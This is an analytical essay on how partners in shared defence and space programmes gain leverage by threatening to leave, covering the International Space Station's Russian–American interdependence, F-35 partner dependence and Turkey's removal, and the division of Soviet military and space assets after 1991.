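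The station orbits about 400 kilometres up, where the thin air still slows it down. It typically sinks about two kilometres a month, so it needs regular engine burns, called reboosts, to raise it again. Russia does most of these with the engines on Zvezda and on its Progress cargo ships, which also bring fuel for Zvezda.

The American segment has most of the solar panels and supplies electricity to the Russian one. It also has four gyroscopes, heavy spinning wheels that keep the station pointing in the right direction without using fuel. Small outside forces gradually push them to their limit, and Russian thrusters then have to fire while the gyroscopes reset. Most of the station's data travels through American relay satellites, although Russia has its own communication links.

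The two segments' computers have to exchange data continuously to share control. When the Russian computers failed in June 2007, controllers had to rely on the American gyroscopes and the engines of a visiting space shuttle until the crew got the computers working again. Shuttle engines have not been available as a backup since the shuttles stopped flying in 2011.

Neither the Russian nor the American segment could have operated normally on its own in 2022. Without Russia, the United States could have controlled the station's orientation for a time but had no regular way to maintain its altitude. Russia would have had engines and fuel but too little electricity. To separate them, crews would have had to disconnect cables and pipes that had been in place for over 20 years, and Russia did not own the module connecting the two segments.

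### The exit rules in Article 28

Under Article 28 of the 1998 agreement, any partner state may withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by giving at least one year's written notice. After one partner gives notice, all the partners must "endeavor to reach agreement" on the terms before the withdrawal takes effect, so that the programme can continue. They are only required to try, so if the talks fail, the partner can still leave when the year is over. *Article 28 Withdrawal*, on the website of the Japanese space agency JAXA, contains the full text.

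The partners' space agencies also have separate memoranda with NASA. When a partner withdraws, its agency automatically leaves its memorandum on the same day, so Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, could not have stayed on after its government left. The European governments count as a single partner, and if one of them withdrew, Europe's collective rights and obligations would stay the same.

The rules for Canada are much stricter, because the partners regarded its contribution as an essential part of the station. If Canada leaves, it must "ensure the effective use and operation" of its equipment by the United States. It must promptly hand over any hardware, drawings, software, spare parts, tools and test equipment the United States requests. The two governments must also negotiate a withdrawal agreement, and if that agreement transfers Canadian equipment the programme needs, the United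 States must pay adequate compensation.

No such duty applies to Russia, Europe or Japan, even though the station needs Russian engines at least as much as it needs a Canadian arm. The clause probably dates from the partners' first agreement, signed in 1988 before Russia joined. Russia was also in a much stronger position than Canada to refuse such terms, because in 1998 it and the United States were each responsible for half of the station.

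If Russia had given notice, the agreement would not have settled what happened to Zvezda. As its owner, Russia could have offered to sell it, rent it out or operate it for a fee, and NASA would have had a year to accept the price or find a substitute. Grossman and Hart analysed this kind of gap in contracts.

Unlike the Eurofighter terms, Article 28 does not require an exit payment. But some obligations continue after a partner leaves, including those on liability and on the exchange of data and goods. The partners also remain bound by an international convention that makes states liable for damage on the ground caused by objects they launch into space. Russia therefore could not have avoided liability for such damage by withdrawing before the station came down.

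### From the first threats to the 2030 extension

In April 2021 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, said that Russia would leave the station from 2025, citing the station's ageing structure. Two months later the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Rogozin, tied the decision to American sanctions on Russian space companies. He said the United States would be responsible for Russia's departure if it kept the sanctions.

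After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the United States announced new sanctions, Rogozin asked on Twitter who would save the station from falling on America or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. He added that the station did not fly over Russia, though its orbit crosses the south of the country. In early April he demanded an end to the sanctions. At the end of that month he said that Moscow had already decided to leave and would give its partners a year's notice.

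President Vladimir Putin replaced Rogozin with Borisov on 15 July. The same day, NASA and Roscosmos announced that they would exchange seats, with Americans flying on Russian Soyuz spacecraft and Russians on American ones. On 26 July Borisov told Putin in a televised meeting that Russia would meet its obligations to its partners but had decided to leave "after 2024". NASA said it had received no formal notice. Within about a day, Russian officials told the agency they wanted to stay until their own station was running.

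Borisov's phrase committed Russia to very little, although it sounded definite. The partners commit to operating the station for a few years at a time, and Russia's existing commitment ran to 2024. He could have meant that Russia would leave in January 2025 or only at some later time. Leaving at the start of 2025 would have required written notice by the start of 2024. Instead, Russia extended its commitment to 2028 in April 2023.

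Dmitry Bakanov, who succeeded Borisov in 2025, still gave 2028 as the agreed date that August. He announced the extension through 2030 on 14 July 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had travelled to the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, where he watched two Russians and an American leave for the station on a Soyuz. Bakanov later told the Russian prime minister that the Americans had asked for the extension, according to the Serbian news report *Rad Međunarodne svemirske stanice produžen do 2030. godine* (2026).

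The 2026 extension was less of a reversal than it may seem, because Roscosmos makes its commitments in four-year steps and NASA's inspector general had written in 2024 that the next decision was due in 2026. Like the small contracts in FCAS, these short commitments create regular opportunities to raise the possibility of leaving, which Russia can do without giving notice under Article 28.

### Was the threat credible?

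Russia would probably not have been better off carrying out its threat, because it had no other station that its crews could readily use. Rogozin had said in 2021 that the first module of a new station would be ready for launch in 2025, but a single unfinished module could not replace a working station. China's Tiangong was not a practical alternative either, because Soyuz spacecraft launched from Baikonur cannot easily reach its orbit. Without the ISS, Russian crews could have made only short flights in a Soyuz.

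Leaving would therefore have deprived cosmonauts, ground crews and the factories that build Soyuz and Progress of most of their work. Russia still needed more time in 2026, when Oleg Kononenko, who runs the cosmonaut training centre, said that the extension to 2030 gave the country important leeway to move to its own station (Lenta.ru, *Важность продления работы МКС для России оценили*, 2026).

Russia had less American money to lose by leaving in 2022 than it had five years earlier, but it still had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts. By mid-2019 NASA had bought 70 Soyuz seats for about $3.9 billion, an average of roughly $55 million each. These purchases largely ended after SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, and the 2022 seat exchange involved no payment.

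Rogozin warned that the station could fall, meaning that a Russian exit could hurt other countries. That gave Russia no more reason to leave, since it would have lost its own modules and might have had to pay for the damage. His threats did not get the sanctions lifted.

There was still good reason to take Roscosmos seriously, because it ended other partnerships that spring. It withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana, refused to launch OneWeb's satellites unless the British government sold its stake in the company, and stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. These decisions lost Russia customers and income, but they did not leave its cosmonauts without a station. They suggest that the Russian government would accept commercial losses for political reasons, though not necessarily the loss of its whole human spaceflight programme.

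NASA could also have good reason to prepare for a Russian exit even if it thought one unlikely. Suppose it saw a 10% chance that Russia would leave five years early, and valued each lost year at the roughly $3 billion it spends on the station annually. The expected loss would be $1.5 billion, not counting the danger to people on the ground.

### How NASA prepared to manage without Russia

NASA has tried several ways of raising the station's orbit without Russian engines. In June 2022 a Cygnus cargo ship, made by the American company Northrop Grumman, raised it slightly. A SpaceX Dragon did the same in November 2024, and another Dragon, launched in August 2025 with extra engines and fuel, raised it several times.

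The Russian threats only partly explain these trials. Cygnus had first tested its engine at the station in 2018, and the ship used in 2022 had arrived just before the invasion of Ukraine. American cargo ships can also replace only part of what Russia provides, because they can push the station while docked but cannot refill Zvezda's tanks as a Progress can.

The larger problem was how to bring the station down. It weighs about 420 tonnes, and large pieces would survive reentry. The partners had long planned to have three Progress ships push it into an empty part of the Pacific. They later concluded that the ships would not provide enough control, and NASA decided to buy a deorbit vehicle, a spacecraft built to steer the station during its final descent.

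NASA first asked companies for information about a vehicle to deorbit the station in August 2022, within weeks of Borisov's announcement. The timing suggests Russia's threats to leave added some urgency, although the NASA Office of Inspector General gives the limits of the Progress ships as the reason. SpaceX won the contract in June 2024 at a price of $843 million, excluding the launch.

The deorbit vehicle reduces NASA's dependence on Russia but does not end it. Under the 2024 plan, Russian Progress ships would keep the station steady and at the right altitude until the vehicle made its final burn. Russia had not then agreed to this plan or to operations after 2028, and NASA's inspector general concluded that without Russia's commitment "the ability to conduct a controlled deorbit is unclear". The inspector general also considered the schedule unrealistic, because SpaceX had about five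 and a half years to deliver and launch the vehicle, while major NASA spaceflight programmes had taken eight and a half on average.

Despite Russia's threats to leave and the dispute over the final date, the two agencies kept planning together for emergencies. In July 2024 they signed an agreement on who would do what if they had to bring the station down early.

NASA's substitutes for Russia have also made it more dependent on SpaceX. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Donald Trump, SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said the company would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft. He withdrew the threat within hours. Boeing's Starliner was supposed to give NASA a second American crew ship, but after thruster failures and helium leaks on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA returned it to Earth without its crew.

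### Air leaks and a damaged launch pad

Russia's leverage also depends on equipment that is wearing out. In 2019 engineers noticed air leaking from the small tunnel to one of the station's eight docking ports, at the rear of Zvezda. They have not permanently stopped the leak. Crews can isolate it by closing a hatch, but closing the hatch permanently would leave the station with one fewer port for cargo ships and increase the fuel it needs to stay in position. By 2024 NASA had given the leak its highest risk rating, but NASA and Roscosmos had not agreed on the leak rate at which the hatch would have to stay closed.

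On 5 June 2026 NASA ordered five of the station's crew into a docked Dragon to prepare for a possible evacuation while Russian cosmonauts worked on the tunnel. The order lasted about two hours. A senior NASA official said the leak had doubled that day from one pound of air to two (about 900 grams), according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026), a Reuters story. Roscosmos said it had found two leaks and quickly sealed one, and that the crew was in no immediate danger.

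Roscosmos then paused the repair to take more measurements. Billings (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*, suggests that the evacuation order may have resulted from a misunderstanding between the two control centres. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Billings that the station could easily replace the lost air. McDowell thought it possible, though unlikely, that a crack would suddenly grow and endanger the station and its crew.

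The leak limits what either side can gain from a threat. Russia cannot demand much for keeping Zvezda in service if the crew might have to close off part of the module anyway. NASA still needs Russian engineers to repair the tunnel, so it cannot just wait for its own replacements.

Russia had also temporarily lost its ability to launch crews. In November 2025 a Soyuz reached the station safely, but its launch wrecked a service platform beneath the pad at Baikonur, which Russia leases from Kazakhstan. This was the only pad Russia was using for flights to the station, so the damage also held up cargo and fuel deliveries. Roscosmos had finished the repairs by mid-July 2026, according to The Moscow Times.

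The seat exchange protects both countries against such failures. If either side has to ground its spacecraft, the other can still bring up at least one person trained to look after each segment. In October 2026, Bakanov said the exchange would continue until 2030, again at NASA's request, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*.

### A Russian station built from inside

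Russia now plans to assemble the first part of its new Russian Orbital Station while it is docked to the International Space Station. A node module with extra docking ports is due to arrive in 2028, followed by a module for science and power. Both will later separate from the International Space Station with the Nauka module, according to RIA Novosti's *Модули РОС будут отделены от МКС после затопления станции* (2026). A core module and two more specialised modules will complete the new station in 2034.

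Roscosmos has not set a date for the separation. It expects to detach the modules once the old station has descended to about 300 kilometres. The air is much denser there than at 400 kilometres, so the new station will probably have to climb soon afterwards or burn a lot of fuel to stay in orbit.

In 2021 Russia expected to have the project's first module ready in 2025. A schedule that Roscosmos approved in July 2024 moved the first launch to 2027 and completion to 2033, and both dates have since slipped by another year, to 2028 and 2034. Under the 2024 plan, Russia would have built a separate station in an orbit passing near the poles, from which crews could have seen all of Russia. By starting at the existing station, Russia gives up that orbit, but it can reuse Nauka and keep its crews in space during construction.

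This approach gives Russia a more realistic alternative than it had in 2022, but the alternative depends on the partnership for several more years. Russia needs the old station to remain safe until the new Russian modules are in place. It also needs the station's descent to be controlled, because an uncontrolled descent could destroy the new modules before they separate.

NASA has considered a similar approach. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, describes a proposal for a government-owned core module with its own engines, which would dock with the station and later depart together with two commercial modules. NASA planned to decide that summer whether to pursue this or continue to rely on stations that companies design and own. If both countries begin their new stations as modules docked to the old one, each will need the other's help to keep it working until they leave.

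The timetable could give Russia more leverage towards the end of the decade. In the plan that GAO describes, the station starts to descend in 2028, partly by using Russian engines, and the American deorbit vehicle arrives in mid-2029. Until then NASA will need Russia for the descent, while Russia may already have the first modules of a new station to move to. A threat to leave would then be more credible than it was in 2022, provided the new modules arrive on time and can support a crew.

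In August 2026 Bakanov said Roscosmos and NASA were still negotiating who would take responsibility for each part of the station's descent, according to Vesti.ru's *Баканов заявил, что Роскосмос и NASA обсуждают условия сведения МКС с орбиты*. In October Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said Moscow was discussing with its partners whether to run the station until 2032. NASA has since said it sees no technical obstacle to operating the station after 2030, according to Govorit Moskva's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*. A further extension would give both countries more time to finish their replacements, but they would have to keep Zvezda's leaking tunnel safe for longer.

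## F-35 partners and the systems the United States controls

On the space station, the United States and Russia each depended on equipment that the other supplied. In the F-35 programme, the partners depend on the United States much more than it depends on them. Partner air forces own their aircraft, but the United States controls most of the software, data and spare parts that keep them useful, so a partner that left could keep all its aircraft and still lose much of their value.

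### What the partners paid for

The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter. Eight countries joined the United States in paying for its development. Britain was the only Level I partner and contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands joined at Level II, with roughly $1 billion and $800 million. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey joined at Level III, with contributions of $125 million to $175 million each, according to a US congressional report cited by Turkish Minute. Together, the eight agreed to pay about $4.4 billion, a little over a tenth of the total development cost of more than $40 billion.

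In return, their companies could compete for work on every F-35, including those built for other countries. Each aircraft contains about $3.6 million of Canadian-made components, according to the Government of Canada's *House Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for officials. At that rate, a thousand aircraft would bring Canadian firms about $3.6 billion.

Partners also gained some influence. Their defence ministries sit on the JSF Executive Steering Board, and in the board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) all nine governments revised the list of planned purchases, which included 100 aircraft for Turkey. But the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the programme, says it represents the US government. Under a contracting clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, only the contracting officer can instruct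 the manufacturers, so a partner that wants something changed has to persuade the Americans first.

The partners did not get the source code or design authority. Britain pushed hardest for more control. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate it independently. That December, *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (Aviation International News, 2006) reported plans for new agreements to calm fears that Washington would withhold what partners needed to maintain and modify the jet. Britain stayed in, and in 2009 an American official said that no partner would receive the source code. Britain's threat had won assurances about using the aircraft but no control over its design. The threat was hard to carry out because no other new fighter could land vertically on the carriers Britain was planning.

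### The terms for leaving

The partners' main agreement dates from 2006 and runs until December 2051. It covers production, maintenance and later development. During the parliament that ended in 2011, a Canadian official told MPs what withdrawing would cost, in testimony published by openparliament.ca.

A country that left but still wanted the F-35 would have to buy it through Foreign Military Sales, the US government's ordinary export channel, and pay the fees. If it no longer wanted the aircraft, it would owe its partners compensation, because they had planned development and tooling around its money. Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the programme. The official could not say how much of that Canada would still owe, only that the sum would be negotiated and "would not be insignificant". Canadian companies would finish their existing contracts but get no new ones, so the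 work would "peter out", the official told MPs.

The Eurofighter agreement capped what a departing country could owe at its declared share of development. An F-35 partner, by contrast, would have to negotiate the amount after announcing its withdrawal, when it had less bargaining power. It could still have the aircraft, which twelve countries buy without being partners. It would mainly lose industrial work, and it would still depend on the same American support as partners and other customers.

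### What an F-35 needs after delivery

A ground-based logistics system records each aircraft's faults and the age of its parts, and mechanics use it to plan repairs and order replacements. The Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) is replacing the original version, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). Press accounts often say that a squadron can work for 30 days without a connection to the system. That figure does not apply to a loss of parts supply.

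The same system carries mission data files to and from the aircraft. The analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*, calls these files "the electronic battle manual for the F-35". They describe known targets and enemy radars, so the aircraft can identify what it detects and follow the route where it is hardest to see. Specialists prepare the files at laboratories on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where several partners have their own staff. Those partners gain some tacit knowledge of the work, but the laboratories are on American soil. If updates end, a file already loaded keeps working but goes out of date as opponents change their radars.

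Losing software upgrades would take longer to affect a partner. Upgrades add weapons and sensors and correct faults, but an air force that stopped receiving them could keep flying the version it had. Partners already wait a long time for upgrades, and the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) describes the latest ones as behind schedule. A partner that was cut off could not simply write its own. 19FortyFive reports that foreign operators may not independently test or modify the aircraft in ways that would endanger its functions.

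Spare parts come from a shared global pool. GAO found that the programme office did not keep complete records of lost parts. One main contractor had lost more than a million parts, worth over $85 million, since May 2018, and the office had reviewed less than 2 per cent of those losses. Without complete records, a partner would struggle to work out how long it could keep its aircraft flying with the parts it could reach.

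Supply problems are already keeping F-35s on the ground, so a partner that lost its supplies would start with availability already low. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The share of time they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent.

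Specialised depots, some of them in partner countries, carry out heavy engine repairs. A host country has trained staff and test equipment, but it still needs parts for an American engine.

There are few public estimates of how long a fleet cut off from US support would stay useful. Apart from the 30-day figure, the times below are inferences from how an air force uses each kind of support.

| Support that stops | First effect | Rough time before it matters |
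|---|---|---|
| Logistics network | Mechanics track repairs and parts by hand | About a month |
| Mission data | The aircraft may not recognise new or altered radars | Weeks in a war, perhaps a year or more in peacetime |
| Software upgrades | No new weapons, and faults remain | Several years |
| Spare parts | Mechanics strip some aircraft to repair others | Months |
| Engine repair | Engines due for overhaul stay out of use | One to several years |

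How many aircraft could fly would probably depend on spare parts. Suppose a country has 40 F-35s, of which 44 per cent, or about 18, are ready at any time. If shortages ground 5 per cent of the ready aircraft each month, the number ready halves in a little over a year; at 10 per cent, it halves in less than seven months. Both rates are illustrative, and stripping grounded aircraft for parts would slow the decline at first.

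A determined government can do better than that. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after Washington stopped supplying it in 1979, by stripping parts from other aircraft, smuggling them in or making them at home. But the F-14 relied far less on updated software and data than the F-35 does, so Iran's experience is better evidence about keeping an aircraft flying than about keeping it useful against a modern opponent.

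### Israel's exception

Israel is the only foreign country that can modify its F-35s, according to 19FortyFive. Its version, the F-35I Adir, carries Israeli electronics and software alongside the American core system. In 2020 Israel received an F-35 built for testing, the only test F-35 delivered to an air force outside the United States.

Israel is not a partner in the programme and buys the F-35 through Foreign Military Sales, so its freedom did not come from paying for development. Britain paid about $2 billion and received less freedom. Israel's electronics industry and its support in Congress probably helped it more than any formal rank in the programme could have. Even with this exception, Israel still depends on the United States for engines and many other parts.

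### How the United States removed Turkey

Turkey joined the development programme in 2002. *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Turkish companies did an estimated 6 to 7 per cent of the industrial work. Turkish Aerospace Industries was the second source for the centre fuselage, and other firms made landing gear, cockpit displays and engine components.

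In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, after failing to agree terms with Washington for the American Patriot system. US officials feared that Russia could use the S-400 to gather intelligence on the F-35's stealth. Turkey formally received its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States. The first S-400 parts reached Turkey in July 2019, and Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme that month.

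In 2021 the United States formally ended the 2006 agreement that included Turkey, and the remaining eight countries signed a new one, according to Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. Europe had ended China's membership of Galileo similarly, by closing one body and opening another. Turkey's removal was an exclusion, since Turkey wanted both the S-400 and its place in the programme.

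The other partners needed new sources for 1,005 parts. Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2019 to let it move $206 million to qualify new suppliers, according to Defense Archives' *Five years after their suspension from the F-35 program*.
- GAO later put the cost at $108 million, according to TurDef's *GAO*.
- Turkey's defence procurement chief, İsmail Demir, told reporters in 2020 that removal would cost the other members up to $600 million, according to Daily Sabah.

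Demir had reason to give a high figure, but the Pentagon's acquisition chief had given a figure of $500 million to $600 million in July 2019. The estimates may also cover different costs. Daily Sabah cited a programme official who warned that parts from the new suppliers could cost more, and an estimate of the one-off cost of setting up production would not include that increase.

Replacing the Turkish suppliers took about three years. By December 2019 the programme had found a new source for every part, though suppliers were not yet making about 15 of them fast enough, according to DefenseMirror's *Turkey's F-35 Program Ouster*. The Pentagon had planned to stop ordering from Turkey after March 2020. It instead let Turkish companies keep delivering until about 2022 to avoid delays, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*. Turkey's removal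 was not the main cause of the programme's parts shortages, which had already risen from 875 a month in July 2018 to more than 8,000 in July 2019.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in 2021 that Turkey had paid $1.4 billion for the F-35 and wanted the money back in some form. Washington has not announced a refund. Turkey had no way to collect the six F-35s it owned, which Breaking Defense reported were still in storage in the United States in July 2026.

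Defense Archives reports that Turkey still had sensitive F-35 production equipment on its soil five years after its suspension from the programme. Turkey also kept the engineers who had used the equipment, and their experience should help with Kaan, the stealthy fighter that Turkey is developing. But current versions of Kaan use American engines, so Turkey's main alternative to an American fighter still needs American approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) reports that the Trump administration notified Congress in June of a possible sale of about 80 engines, and that nine members sponsored a resolution against it in July.

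### Turkey's attempt to return

On 1 December 2026, President Donald Trump said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s and that the United States would then supply F-35s. The State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed and that Turkey could not acquire F-35s while it still had S-400s.

Under a law of December 2019, the administration cannot lift the ban on F-35 transfers to Turkey until 90 days after it certifies that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it will not reacquire it, and has bought no other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35. Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, wants to settle the matter before 2027, but even certification on 31 December 2026 would leave the ban in place until the end of March.

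Turkey also has to find somewhere to send the S-400s. The Congressional Research Service mentions a report of talks about reselling them to the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia was another possibility, but Greece's defence minister said in December that his Saudi counterpart had dismissed the idea. His account is not neutral, because Greece opposes an F-35 sale to Turkey. Congress may also resist Turkey's return, which eighteen members spoke out against in July, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *18 Members of Congress speak out against Turkey’s reinstatement* (2026).

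The United States and Turkey may be discussing different deals. In July the Congressional Research Service described a purchase of 40 aircraft. On 30 November, Güler asked to return to the programme and buy 100 on the original terms, according to The Levant Files' *Turkey Ready to Relinquish S-400 Ownership in Bid to Rejoin F-35 Programme* (2026). Selling Turkey 40 aircraft would mainly need American consent, but giving Turkish companies their old work back would mean taking it from the suppliers that replaced them. Turkish officials said on 3 December that talks would continue, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials* reported.

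### The argument over a kill switch

In early March 2025 the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. European and Canadian politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable their F-35s remotely. SOFX's *Pentagon Rejects F-35 ‘Kill Switch’ Fears as Allies Reassess Purchases* (2025) names Germany, Portugal and Canada among the worried countries.

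The F-35 programme office said, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Switzerland's defence department had said on 10 March that remote control or blocking "is not possible" and that the country could use the aircraft autonomously for its defence, according to Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information*. No public evidence contradicts these denials, but few outsiders could check them without the source code.

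Critics answer that Washington would not need a kill switch. Gizmodo argues that the need for American software has much the same effect. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Will Lockheed’s F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025) also pointed out that many customers depend on mission data files. Denying that a kill switch exists does not answer this objection, because operators could still run out of parts.

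The dependence is well documented, but the claim that Washington would use it against an ally already flying the F-35 is an inference. Turkey is only a partial precedent because it never had the aircraft at home. If Washington did cut off such an ally, a remote switch could ground the fleet in the middle of a war, while an end to supplies would leave the government weeks or months to fight or negotiate.

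If the United States withheld support, other customers would have reason to consider other suppliers, and a partner could retaliate by stopping deliveries of the parts it makes. Britain, for example, builds the rear fuselage of every F-35. But Turkey's removal suggests that the programme can replace even a large supplier in a few years, and a partner that stopped deliveries would also disrupt the shared pool of parts its own air force relies on. When Britain suspended some arms exports to Israel in September 2024, it exempted F-35 parts sent to the pool, saying it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet.

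The United States may benefit from this dependence even without making a threat. A government that expects to need new mission data from it has a reason to avoid quarrels with it. Such influence is hard to document because it would mainly prevent disputes.

### What buyers have decided since 2025

Most of the countries that voiced doubts had already committed to the F-35. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in choosing it. But in October 2025 Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more, despite its dispute with Trump over Greenland. It already had trained crews, bases and the first aircraft, so switching would have meant paying for a second fleet. The Netherlands, which had decided in 2024 to buy six more, also kept its F-35s.

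Spain had not ordered any F-35s, which made refusing them easier. In August 2025 its defence ministry ruled them out in favour of European fighters, though the Franco-German project it was counting on has since collapsed. Refusing is harder for its navy, because the F-35 is the only new aircraft that could replace the Harrier jump jets on its carrier. Switzerland decided in December 2025 to buy fewer than the 36 it had planned because the price had risen, not because it feared a kill switch.

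Canada has kept its decision open the longest. Prime Minister Mark Carney put the purchase of 88 aircraft under review in March 2025, when Canada had committed to only 16. The air force received its first two in October 2026, and the defence minister said the government would take all the time it needed to decide on the rest, according to The Canadian Press's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026).

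The Swedish company Saab has lined up Canadian firms to build its Gripen fighter in Canada if Ottawa chooses it (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). This makes Canada's alternative to the F-35 more believable than a minister's warning would. But the alternative loses value with time, because Canada plans to retire its CF-18 fighters by 2032 and a new production line would take years to set up.

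A smaller order could also mean less work for Canadian companies. The official who described the withdrawal terms told MPs that Canada had received almost no new opportunities while it remained uncommitted to buying, according to openparliament.ca. With a mixed fleet, Canada would still depend on American support for its F-35s and would have to pay for a second set of training and spare parts. The Gripen would not free Canada from American control either, because the current version has an American engine and Washington must approve its export.

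## Soviet military and space assets after 1991

All fifteen Soviet republics left the union within a few months in 1991, whereas the F-35 programme would continue if one country left. The republics had belonged to a single state, so they had no partnership agreement to consult. A Soviet law of 1990 gave a departing republic up to five years to settle questions of property, but the union broke up too quickly for anyone to follow it. The republics had to divide some 30,000 nuclear warheads, a navy and a space programme after they had separated.

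### Fixed and movable property

The 1983 Vienna Convention on the succession of states offered a legal starting point. When a state dissolves, immovable property such as a launch pad goes to the new state where it is located. Movable property goes to the successor whose territory it served, and the successors share the rest in equitable proportions, unless they agree otherwise. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives* summarises the general principle as being that ownership follows control of the territory.

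Governments never fully accepted these rules. The conference adopted the convention by 54 votes to 11, with the United States, Britain and France voting against, according to *United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983). The convention has not entered into force.

By the convention's logic, a missile silo in Ukraine belonged to Ukraine, but ownership of the missile inside was less clear because it could be moved and had served the whole union. The republics therefore dealt with strategic weapons separately from other state property. In December 1991, 11 of them formed the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) and agreed on a joint command for these weapons.

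*Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) uses Ukrainian and American archives to show that this settled little. Ukraine's parliament had already claimed all Soviet assets on Ukrainian soil that September. In December 1992 its foreign ministry said that Ukraine had had an "undeniable" right to become a nuclear state but still intended to disarm.

Some commanders moved equipment to Russia before governments could agree who owned it. The aircraft carrier *Admiral Kuznetsov*, built in Mykolaiv, Ukraine, left the Black Sea for Russia's Arctic coast in December 1991 and did not return. In February 1992 six Su-24M bombers flew from a Ukrainian base to Belarus, supposedly for training, then went on to Russia and did not come back either.

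### Baikonur and the radars

Kazakhstan inherited the Baikonur launch site, from which the Soviet Union had launched all its cosmonauts, because it could not be moved. Kazakhstan had no rockets of its own, and Russia had no other site for crewed flights. In 1994 they agreed on a 20-year lease at $115 million a year, under which Kazakhstan kept the title but gave up daily control. The land, buildings and equipment came under Russian jurisdiction, along with the nearby city of Leninsk, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians, Kazakhs Set Space Base Lease*. Russian law would apply there and residents would use Russian money.

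In January 2004 the two presidents extended the Baikonur lease to 2050 at the same rent. Karnozov reported that Russia wanted to revise the terms and had threatened to move all its military launches, and some commercial ones, to other sites. The threat was believable for military satellites, which Russia could launch from Plesetsk in northern Russia, but not for crews, who still leave for the International Space Station from Baikonur.

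American prices have more than doubled since 1994, so the fixed rent has lost over half its value. Orda.kz's *Baikonur* reports that a Kazakh minister nevertheless called it "a completely adequate amount", and that Kazakhstan is gradually taking parts of the site out of the lease while Russia still pays the full rent. In 2012 Russia was spending another $160 million a year to run the site, according to The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Mulls Ending Russia's Cosmodrome Lease* (2012). Russia has since opened a spaceport in its Far East, which gives it a better alternative if it leaves Baikonur. In May 2025 Kazakhstan denied local reports that Russia would leave between 2026 and 2028 (The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Denies Russia Plans Early Exit From Baikonur Spaceport* (2025)).

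The Soviet Union had built many of its early-warning radars near its borders, to detect incoming missiles sooner, and several were outside Russia after the breakup. Latvia let Russia operate the one at Skrunda only until August 1998. Azerbaijan leased the Gabala radar to Russia until 2012, when the two governments failed to agree on a much higher rent. Ukraine ran two radars, near Mukachevo and Sevastopol, with its own staff and sold the data to Russia, which stopped using the radars in 2009.

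Russia needed the radars that other states hosted, but those states had no other likely customer. Their location gave them leverage roughly until Russia built replacements on its own territory.

### Factories without their customer

Ukraine's missile industry was too large to move. Polina Sinovets notes that the Pivdenne design bureau, the Pivdenmash plant and related firms had produced 70 per cent of Soviet land-based strategic missiles (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear*, a discussion of Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb*). Russia needed Pivdenmash to service the heavy SS-18 missiles on its territory.

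But Ukraine's missile industry also needed Russian orders. The START II arms treaty of January 1993 committed Russia to giving up land-based missiles with several warheads, which were Ukraine's speciality. Sinovets believes that Moscow used the treaty partly to end its dependence on Ukrainian factories. Ukraine kept the buildings and most of the engineers, but in 1995 Pivdenne sold Russia the technical documents for an unfinished missile, which Russia developed into the Topol-M.

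The Mykolaiv shipyard had built all the Soviet Union's aircraft carriers. In 1991 the *Varyag*, a sister ship of the *Kuznetsov*, was about two thirds complete there. Ukraine could not afford to finish the ship and Russia would not pay for it. Ukraine sold the hull in 1998 for $20 million, and China put it into service in 2012 as its first carrier. Russia has not built a carrier since 1991. Ukraine had inherited the yard, but neither country could build carriers there without the other.

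### The fleet and the bombers

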